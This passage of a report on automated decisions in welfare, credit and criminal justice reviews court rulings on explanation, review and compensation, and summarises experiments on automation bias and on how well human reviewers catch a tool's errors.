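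| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | No specific duty | No general duty, but a person can intervene where the safeguards provide for it | Meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions | Human intervention and a right to contest, or the safeguards in the authorising law |
| United Kingdom | No specific duty in the 2025 Act | A reviewer needs authority to change the result for involvement to count as meaningful | Information about significant, solely automated decisions | Representations, human intervention and a right to contest |
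| Canada: federal directive | Documentation from level II, courses from level III | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Notice and explanation, scaled to the level | Existing routes of appeal, which the department must point out |
| United States: federal memorandum | Training for operators of high-impact AI | Human oversight suited to the risk | No general duty to notify the individual | Timely human review and appeal, where appropriate |
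| Australia: federal rules | Staff training under the government's AI policy | No general rule | General statement in the privacy policy from 10 December 2026 | Depends on the statute behind the decision |

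## What courts have decided about explanation, review and compensation

The GDPR gives people rights over solely automated decisions but doesn't define "decision", and courts have to settle such points when somebody sues. For someone like Rosa, the four most important questions are whether software or a person made the decision, what explanation she can demand, what the agency should have checked before it used the tool, and who pays for her loss. Judges have partly answered all four, often on narrower grounds than news reports suggest.

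### When a score is already a decision

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, first considered Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023. A lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data behind this information, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

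In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA calculated credit scores automatically, and the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If a lender relies heavily on such a score, producing it is itself an automated decision.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. A welfare agency that buys a fraud score from a company could leave Rosa in the same position.

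The case concerned private credit, but the reasoning also fits public agencies. If Daniel and his colleagues refuse nearly every claim with a red banner, the score is probably the decision, whoever signs the letter, but it probably isn't if they overrule half the banners. The court named no percentage, so an agency that doesn't record how often its staff overrule the tool cannot tell which rules apply to it.

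In the same judgment, the CJEU held that a statute authorising automated decisions must provide at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give her view, and a right to challenge the decision. National parliaments therefore have less freedom than the wording of Article 22 suggests.

The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to the law firm Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023), the German court still had to examine whether a national statute provided a valid exception. British courts don't have to follow the ruling, because it came after the United Kingdom left the EU.

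### When a computer's letter is not a decision

An Australian court had to decide whether a computer-generated letter bound the tax office that sent it. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer discussed the case with both men, entered some details into a template for bulk letters, and did not read the letter before it went out. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich borrowed the money from a bank, which had seen the letter, and paid on time. The office later refused to cancel most of the remaining interest.

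In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia thought the natural reading of the letter was that this payment would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had not reached a conclusion, because he wrongly believed he had no authority over such a large sum. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen very often.

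Justice Kerr, dissenting, wrote that the expectation of human thought behind every decision was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. Kerr reasoned that if the officer had dictated a letter and signed it without checking for a typist's mistake, the agency could not have disowned it by pointing to what the officer had meant.

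Kerr has the better argument, because the agency chooses its templates and decides who checks them, while the recipient can only read what the agency sends. His approach would not have bound the tax office to every mistake, since Australian law sometimes lets an agency remake a decision that was invalid from the start, though the office had chosen not to argue that.

In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018). A senior tax official called the office's refusal to cancel the interest "a bad look", and an article in the *E-Journal of Tax Research*, *‘It is a bad look’*, took its title from the remark.

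The ruling doesn't apply to most fully automated decisions in Australia. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, identified 35 federal statutes that let computers make decisions and typically treat the result as the responsible official's own decision. Social security law is one of them, so a welfare recipient doesn't have to show that anybody thought about her case. Parliament passed most of these provisions with little or no debate. The social security provision was a small part of a 2001 bill about debt recovery.

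*Pintarich* matters more for partly automated work, in which an official starts a process and software writes the outcome. As agencies use more generated text, officials will send more letters that don't match what they intended. A future recipient may be able to win by arguing that the letter was a contract, or that fairness prevents the agency from going back on it. Pintarich's lawyers raised these arguments only on appeal, and the court ruled that this was too late.

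### What explanation a person can demand

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score showing very good credit and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". This didn't explain the refusal, and the company claimed trade secret protection for everything else.

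In the judgment, published by BAILII, the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let a person understand and challenge the decision.

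For Rosa, such an explanation might be: "You scored 0.71. Without the second job in our records, you would have scored 0.48, and we review claims above 0.65." She could then correct her record, but she still wouldn't know how often the model is wrong about cleaners, and she would need to know that to challenge the model itself.

The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. Case-by-case review is a sensible compromise, but it depends on a judge or regulator who understands the material. The right to an explanation applies only to decisions that are solely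 automated, but since the SCHUFA ruling these have included scores that others rely on strongly.

American defendants have won less. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret.

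The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate his scores and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that any report containing the scores must include written warnings. Those warnings must state that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that the scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular person as dangerous, and that some studies suggest the tool may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. They must also state that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that its makers had not designed it for sentencing.

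These warnings are good, but they leave the judge with little to act on. She learns that the score may be too high for a Black defendant but not by how much, so she can only ignore the score or guess how far to adjust it. Loomis could correct a wrong answer about his past, but he couldn't find out whether the company gave a correct answer too much weight. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. Under the CJEU's approach, a judge could at least have examined the weights in private.

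### What an agency must check before it uses a tool

South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this, and the Court of Appeal ruled largely in his favour in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The court found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate. It also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which obliges British public bodies to consider how their work might discriminate.

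The court held that the police force should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities. Nobody had shown that the software was biased, but the court did not accept this as a defence. The judges understood why the manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to describe its training data, but held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. An officer checked each match before anyone approached the person, which the judges also found insufficient because people can make mistakes too.

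*Bridges* matters to any British agency that buys a scoring tool, because a vendor's refusal to disclose information no longer excuses the agency from its equality duty. However, the duty requires an inquiry, not a particular result. DWP has measured how its Universal Credit advances model treats different groups, so it may satisfy the duty even though the figures are uncomfortable. Bridges himself obtained a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but the ruling did not ban facial recognition.

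Two American cases about home care reached similar results on different legal grounds. Idaho used a spreadsheet formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. The formula's designers had discarded about two-thirds of their original records because the data were incomplete or unreliable. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge ruled in 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that using it to set budgets was arbitrary and violated due process. The judgment is one of the few in which a court examined the quality of a tool's data.

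Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to decide how many hours of care disabled people needed, and many people lost hours. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece by the entrepreneur Reuben Steiger, mentions that a court struck the tool down. The state supreme court upheld an order against it in 2017 because the responsible department had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. Lawyers for the claimants also discovered that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, but the lack of notice would have been enough to block even a flawless algorithm. If the department had followed the procedure, a faulty tool might have survived.

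### The South African grant case

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost no income. Regulations of April 2022 allowed only online applications and relied on automated checks of bank accounts and government databases. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the grant reached 16 million people when it began and 5.6 million by 2022. The government had estimated that about 18.3 million qualified.

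The bank check treated any deposit as income. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) gives the example of an unemployed person who collects relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral and then loses the grant because the money passed through their account. A loan or a payment from a stokvel, an informal savings club, can have the same effect. Rosa had this problem with her sister's £900. It is worse in South Africa, where many people get by on shared money and the appeal is also online.

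The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants sued in July 2023. In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the North Gauteng High Court ruled for them in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). He declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. According to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*, he ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income threshold with the cost of living and progressively increase the grant.

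The government appealed, which under South African law normally suspends the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by late November. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the judges asked whether the government's kiosks did enough for people without phones or internet access. The government warned that complying with Twala's order could cost up to R139 billion a year. Paying 18.3 million people at the current rate would cost about R81 billion, so the government's figure must also assume a higher grant or more recipients, and doesn't measure what accurate checks would cost.

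Roberts (2026) reports that the applicants put the databases' error rate at 33% and said the agency rejected 99% of appeals. The appeal court has not ruled on either figure. If both are roughly right, the appeals can hardly have been a real review, because many people with wrong records would have had good grounds to appeal. The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case to advise the court, argued that the constitution imposes a heightened duty of care on a government that automates welfare decisions. If the judges accept this, their ruling would go further than *Bridges*, because the agency would have to make the tool reliable and open to challenge as well as investigate its faults.

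### Who pays: Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, a fraud detection system, in October 2013. When a claim didn't match an employer's records, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the software could make a finding of fraud without human involvement. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to recover the money. According to a lawsuit by claimants, the software also spread earnings evenly across a period, much as Robodebt did.

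The Contrarian writes that an audit found 93% of the system's flags to be wrong. That figure comes from the agency's own review of about 22,000 fraud findings that the software made alone. A wider review later found error rates of 85% in roughly 40,000 fully automated findings and 44% in about 22,600 findings in which staff took some part. Human involvement may have reduced errors, although the two groups of cases probably differed in other ways, and an agency that is wrong about fraud 44% of the time still does serious harm. Some of the people it wrongly accused of fraud may have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

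Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the state in 2015. The agency argued that they had missed a six-month deadline, which it counted from the finding of fraud. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the six months began when the agency took their money. In 2022, it ruled four to three that they could claim damages for a breach of the state constitution's due process guarantee, although no statute provided for this. The state then agreed to pay US$20 million.

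The 2022 ruling is important because a refund only returns what the agency took, while damages can also cover an eviction or a bankruptcy that followed. It is also fragile because it rests on one state's constitution and a one-vote majority, and people in other states may have no such claim.

Claimants also sued the companies that helped build and run MiDAS. These claims are harder to win because constitutional rights mainly bind governments. Claimants must show that the company was acting for the state and that its own work caused their loss, and the company can reply that the agency chose the rules. In 2019 a federal appeals court let a due process claim proceed against several agency officials, but the litigation never established that a vendor must generally compensate people wrongly accused because of its software. Agencies could partly address this by requiring in their contracts that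 the provider share the cost of such errors.

### Why product liability may not cover a refused benefit

The EU's new Product Liability Directive appears to offer a way to claim compensation from providers. It expressly treats software as a product, except free and open-source software not supplied commercially. A person harmed by a defective product must show the defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date.

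The directive limits compensation to death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial loss, and according to its preamble, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't create liability under it either. If a faulty fraud model costs Rosa £3,000 in rent support, she can't recover that financial loss from the provider under these rules.

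She might have a claim under the directive if the refusal made her clinically depressed and a doctor could connect the illness to the software. But the provider would reply that its tool only produced a score and that the agency made the decision. An agency that wrote its own tool might argue that it isn't engaged in commercial activity. The directive is much better suited to a medical device that gives the wrong dose than to a tool that stops someone's income.

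The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. In the EU, Rosa would do better to claim under the GDPR, which gives people a right to compensation from an organisation that breaks its rules. She would have to show a breach, such as inaccurate data or an unlawful automated decision, and that it caused her a loss. National law on the liability of public authorities may also help her, but it differs from country to country.

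### Compensation at the agency's discretion

People who can't sue may have to ask the agency that harmed them for money. Australia has three such remedies: a scheme for losses caused by defective administration; "act of grace" payments, which the government can make when it has no legal duty to pay; and waivers of debts owed to the state. They are useful when an official made a mistake without breaking the law, but nobody has a right to a payment.

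The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (March 2026) summarised an investigation of four departments and agencies, including Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found their handling of financial remedies "defensive, passive, secretive, inconsistent and untimely", to varying degrees, and believed the same problems were almost certainly more widespread.

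Anderson found that the agencies were not proactively repairing large-scale errors. An agency that discovers a faulty formula in its software can usually list everyone it affected, because the same program processed their claims. Yet under these schemes people generally have to apply one by one, and many will not know that there was an error. Anderson also found that agencies didn't offer reasonable help with claims or learn from them. His five recommendations mostly concern clearer policy guidance, which may make the schemes fairer but will not create a right to payment.

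British payments can be just as modest. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 to 51 child benefit claimants, or about £63 each. This may cover a few unnecessary phone calls, but not the losses of a family that fell behind with its rent. Agencies would do better to pay everyone affected by a known error a fixed sum automatically and let those with larger losses claim more. The Dutch recovery programme for parents already does something like this, although it has taken years to work out who qualifies.

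### What litigation shows and misses

A lawsuit can force an agency to reveal information it would rather not disclose. The Idaho claimants obtained a formula that the state had called a trade secret, and those in Arkansas found an error that the department had missed. An inquiry can also force disclosure, but a government or watchdog has to open it, whereas a claimant can start a case without anyone's permission.

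Legal remedies usually come late. OQ complained in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later. In a dispute over a €10 phone contract, CK won a final judgment in 2019 but was still trying to enforce it in 2025. Michigan paid its settlement long after MiDAS had stopped making fraud findings on its own. The Contrarian describes how Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana, lost her benefits in 2009 because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital, and won her appeal the day after she died.

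Most people also can't sue without help. Pintarich had an accountant and about A$300,000 in interest at stake. The South African and American welfare cases depended on legal aid lawyers and campaign groups, and Steiger points out that one lawyer can't keep up with a national rollout. An error that costs a hundred thousand people £60 each may never reach a judge, because no single loss justifies the expense of suing.

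Judges decide only what the parties put before them, so they may strike down a dangerous tool over a missing public notice without learning how often it was wrong. They also tend to order more human involvement as the remedy. The judges in *Bridges* recognised that the officer who checks a match can also make a mistake, but they had no evidence of how often officers do.

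## Experiments on whether people catch a tool's errors

A person checking a tool's output can accept a wrong output or reverse a correct one. Most agencies can't count either kind of mistake, because they don't know which outputs were wrong. Researchers who run experiments usually know, because they choose the cases.

### When a second look adds errors

Take a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer, and call the share of its answers that are wrong *e*. A reviewer looks at every answer, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses a share *o* of the right ones. The share of wrong answers after the review is:

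*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The first part is the errors the reviewer missed, and the second is the errors she introduced.

At a threshold of 0.65, the fraud model at Rosa's agency misclassifies 5% of claims. Out of 10,000, it flags 400 honest people and misses 100 frauds. Suppose caseworkers check all 10,000 results, correct 40% of the errors and reverse 5% of the correct results. They fix 200 errors and leave 300, but they also reverse 475 of the 9,500 correct results. The agency ends up with 775 errors (7.75%), compared with 500 if nobody had reviewed the results.

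Review reduces the number of errors only if *c*/*o* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, so a more accurate tool is harder for a reviewer to improve on. For a tool that errs 5% of the time, the threshold is 19, and a reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors must reverse fewer than about 2% of the correct results to reduce the total. For a tool that errs 30% of the time, the threshold is about 2.3, and the caseworkers in the example would cut the error rate from 30% to 21.5%.

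The effect of review also depends on which results the agency sends to caseworkers. If they check only the 500 flagged claims, four in five of the results they see are wrong, so even a fairly careless review helps. At the same rates as before, they clear 160 of the 400 honest claimants and mistakenly release five of the 100 flagged frauds. Errors across all 10,000 claims fall from 500 to 345. The 100 frauds the tool missed remain undetected because caseworkers don't check unflagged claims.

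The formula gives all errors equal weight. If a tenant loses her flat because of a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful award costs the agency £50, a review that prevents one wrongful refusal but causes several wrongful awards may be well worth having. The formula also treats *c* and *o* as fixed, although a reviewer may become less watchful if the tool is rarely wrong. And it leaves out delay, the cost of the reviewers, and the claimant's interest in having a person hear her case. That interest can justify a review that doesn't improve accuracy, but the agency shouldn't describe such a review as a protection against errors.

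### Eighty students and an unreliable assistant

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in 1999. The task imitated a cockpit, but the participants were 80 undergraduates, not pilots. They took part for course credit, as Skitka explains in *Automation*, her report to NASA.

Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred. They also watched a map and four gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

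Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Researchers call it an omission error when a person overlooks a problem because the tool didn't report it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Students with the aid did this in an average of 3.92 of six cases (65%), even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

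These percentages became famous as a warning about automation, as in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid's benefit on the 88 events it handled correctly outweighed its harm on the other 12.

The students' own checking, however, added little to the aid's accuracy. Someone who always followed the aid would have got 88 events right. The students avoided about 47% of its errors but went wrong on 5.6% of the events it had handled correctly, a net gain of less than one event in 100. Checking a tool with a 5% error rate in the same way would have raised the error rate to about 8%.

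The students followed the aid even though they knew it could be wrong. On average, they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation among 39 students, but the findings suggest that an agency can't solve the problem just by telling staff that a tool is imperfect, since these students already knew that theirs was.

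Pilots did no better in a separate simulation that Aviation Today describes. The researchers showed them a false fire warning after reminding them of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, though they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

### Risk scores and bail

A judge deciding on bail cannot check a tool's prediction the way a pilot can check an automated aid against a cockpit gauge, because nobody knows yet whether the defendant will return to court. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied this kind of uncertain prediction with 554 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay.

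The researchers trained a model on records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial. It was about as accurate as the tools courts use. Each participant read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Some participants also saw the model's estimate. Participants received $2 and could earn up to $2 more, depending on their accuracy.

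Participants who saw the model's score were more accurate than those who didn't, but less accurate than the model. They gave a risk of at least 50% to 14.8% of the defendants who caused no trouble, compared with 17.7% for participants who didn't see the score and 10.1% for the model. Participants changed the score in about six out of ten cases, usually for the worse. The ten people who said they had followed the model completely did best.

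The model was more accurate than the participants, but it may have been only slightly better than giving every defendant the same estimate. On the researchers' accuracy scale, where 1 is perfect, answering 50% for every defendant would score 0.75. Unaided participants averaged 0.756, participants with the model's risk score 0.786, and the model 0.807. About 30% of the released defendants broke their conditions. If the sample resembled that wider group, answering 30% every time would have scored about 0.79, slightly more than the participants who had the risk score and slightly less than the model.

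Participants were also bad at telling when to trust the score. Their opinion of its accuracy was not significantly related to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did. Judges who keep the final say may still be able to tell a good score from a bad one.

Participants introduced errors unevenly, raising the model's estimate for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. The model did not use race, but the profiles included it. Much of the difference came from previous arrests and convictions, which Black defendants had more of on average. The model had already accounted for these, so participants who raised its estimate because of them were counting them twice, a mistake an official could make without conscious prejudice.

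In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) report a later experiment with 2,140 laypeople. Participants who saw a risk score gave risk more weight in the decision itself. A bail judge must also consider the defendant's liberty, so better predictions can still lead to worse decisions if the judge gives risk too much weight.

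### Advice that confirms what people already think

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked whether people defer to software more than to a human adviser. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts. Some received a prediction from an algorithm, and others received the same prediction from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert.

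This result complicates the usual account of automation bias. If Daniel would accept a colleague's mistaken note as easily as a red banner, the problem is how he handles advice in general, and replacing the software with an expert won't solve it. The result is still compatible with Skitka's, because she compared people who had an aid with people who had none, whereas all the Dutch participants received advice from some source.

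The second experiment also found what the researchers call selective adherence: participants were more likely to follow negative advice when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. With selective adherence, the errors a reviewer catches depend partly on who was flagged. She may correct most of the wrongful flags on people she finds sympathetic and hardly any on people she already distrusts, and the average *c* would not show this difference.

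In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants again showed no special deference to the algorithm, and this time they showed no selective adherence either. The researchers suggested that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently been in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have guessed the purpose of the experiment, and officials who avoid stereotypes in a survey may not do so when they are tired at work. The result is encouraging, but it needs to be replicated when no such scandal is in the news.

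Another Dutch team, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), tested a mock predictive policing system on police officers. In *'Just like I thought'*, they report that officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement. This gives some protection against bad recommendations when an officer's judgement is sound, but it also means that a good recommendation won't correct an officer who is wrong.

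The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of oversight, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The test involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

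One group decided alone, a second had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

People who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the neutral model this preference disappeared, and with the biased model participants favoured men. The biased model also led them to disfavour Italians. Participants followed it as readily as the neutral one, despite the warning.

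Yet they didn't follow either model closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always accepting the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main pattern as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a tool's advice even when it is good. An agency that saw such low agreement could conclude that its staff were thinking independently, even though the model was still making their decisions more discriminatory.

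The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants, who put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to reject a recommendation. They also complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

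Algorithm aversion also occurs outside banking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the American military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The cadets were no better than the public at avoiding this second mistake. Measuring only automation bias would make the cadets look like excellent reviewers, because it would leave out the errors they add by rejecting correct advice.

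### Whether people and software do better together

Experiments differ so much that it is risky to generalise from any one of them. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone. But on average it did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect by statistical convention.

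When people outperformed the software, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the software was better, adding people tended to make its results worse. A likely reason is that only people who are good at a task can tell when advice about it is wrong. Tasks that involved a decision, such as classifying a case, showed losses, while tasks that involved creating something did better.

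Supporters and opponents of human oversight can both misuse this result. If a department reports that its staff do better with a tool than without it, that is useful, but it doesn't show that they do better than the tool alone. A department that wants to remove its caseworkers can't rely on the average, because it covers tasks very unlike a benefit claim. Either department needs to test the tool alone, its caseworkers alone and the two together on the same claims.

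### Explanations

An explanation may make a tool safe when it contains a fact that Daniel can check, such as a second job. Often it lists only factors and their weights, and he can't tell whether a weight is wrong. Yet officials often hear that a tool will be safe if it comes with an explanation.

The evidence for explanations of that kind is weak. The professionals in the Commission's experiment saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, including a minus sign beside "female", and the biased model still influenced them. Selten and his colleagues found that explanations had no effect on police officers' trust in a recommendation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

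In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen compared explanations with other ways of presenting a model's estimate. They had 1,156 participants predict defendants' behaviour and 732 predict whether borrowers would repay. Some saw only a profile, and others also saw the model's estimate. The remaining groups saw the estimate with one change, such as an explanation, a form already filled in with the model's answer, or the actual outcome after each case.

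Every version except the one with immediate feedback reliably made people more accurate than they were without the model. That exception is surprising because people normally learn from feedback, but one defendant's behaviour is very weak evidence of whether a 40% estimate was right. Participants couldn't judge the model's accuracy or adjust their reliance to match it under any of the conditions, and racial bias remained in how they used the score. Explanations may therefore improve accuracy somewhat, but they didn't make participants competent reviewers.

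### Making people decide first

In another of Green and Chen's conditions, participants made their own prediction, then saw the model's estimate and predicted again. This condition produced the most accurate predictions about both defendants and borrowers. The design is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before accepting an answer.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of presenting a tool's advice on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for a meal. They report that people who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it were less likely to accept wrong advice than people who saw it with an explanation from the start. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy mental effort, so a design that works well on average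 may do little for the people who most need it.

At Rosa's agency, Daniel could read her file and record whether he sees signs of fraud before he uncovers the score. If this takes him five extra minutes per file, he needs two and a half more hours to clear his 30 files a day. Without those hours, he will soon learn to type "no concerns" without reading the file properly. The agency would be wiser to use this method for a sample of files or for the most serious decisions. Recording his initial judgement also lets the agency see when he changed his mind after seeing the score, and later compare those changes with the outcomes.

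Deciding first does not protect Rosa from Daniel's own prejudices. If he thinks cleaners with irregular hours are probably hiding income, he will write that down and then find the red banner convincing.

### Accountability, reminders and a second person

Telling reviewers that they will have to answer for their decisions costs almost nothing, and it has worked with students. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes such accountability as important for experts in the public eye, such as elected judges.

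Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable made no significant difference in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, the experiment gives little support for simply adding a line about personal responsibility to a caseworker's screen.

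The effect probably also depends on what people have to answer for. The students had to answer for their accuracy. In many offices, officials who wrongly reject a flag must explain themselves, while those who wrongly accept one can say they followed the system, which encourages them to defer to it. To get the students' result, an agency would have to review accepted flags as strictly as rejected ones.

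In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, the aid displayed the word "Verify" with every instruction for half of them. Neither this reminder nor working in pairs reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed or the number of events they missed. Only an explicit lesson about these two kinds of error helped. It cut the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on the events they missed.

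The result for pairs is relevant to the EU's two-person rule for remote biometric identification. Skitka's pairs shared one screen, and the second student was also doing multiplication problems. Two officers who check a face separately, as the EU rule requires, should do better. But they will still see the same match from the same software, so if the photograph is misleading, both may make the same mistake.

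One reason for such uneven results is that people accept wrong outputs in different ways. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because training and new procedures don't address all the causes of this behaviour. A caseworker may not open the payslips, may open them but trust the computer's output over them, or may read them without noticing that they contradict the output. A reminder to check can help only in the first case. Training, new procedures and reminders don't help much if the payslips aren't in the file.

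### Advice from language models

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. That fits the older experiments. But few studies have tested officials using language models on cases like those they decide at work.

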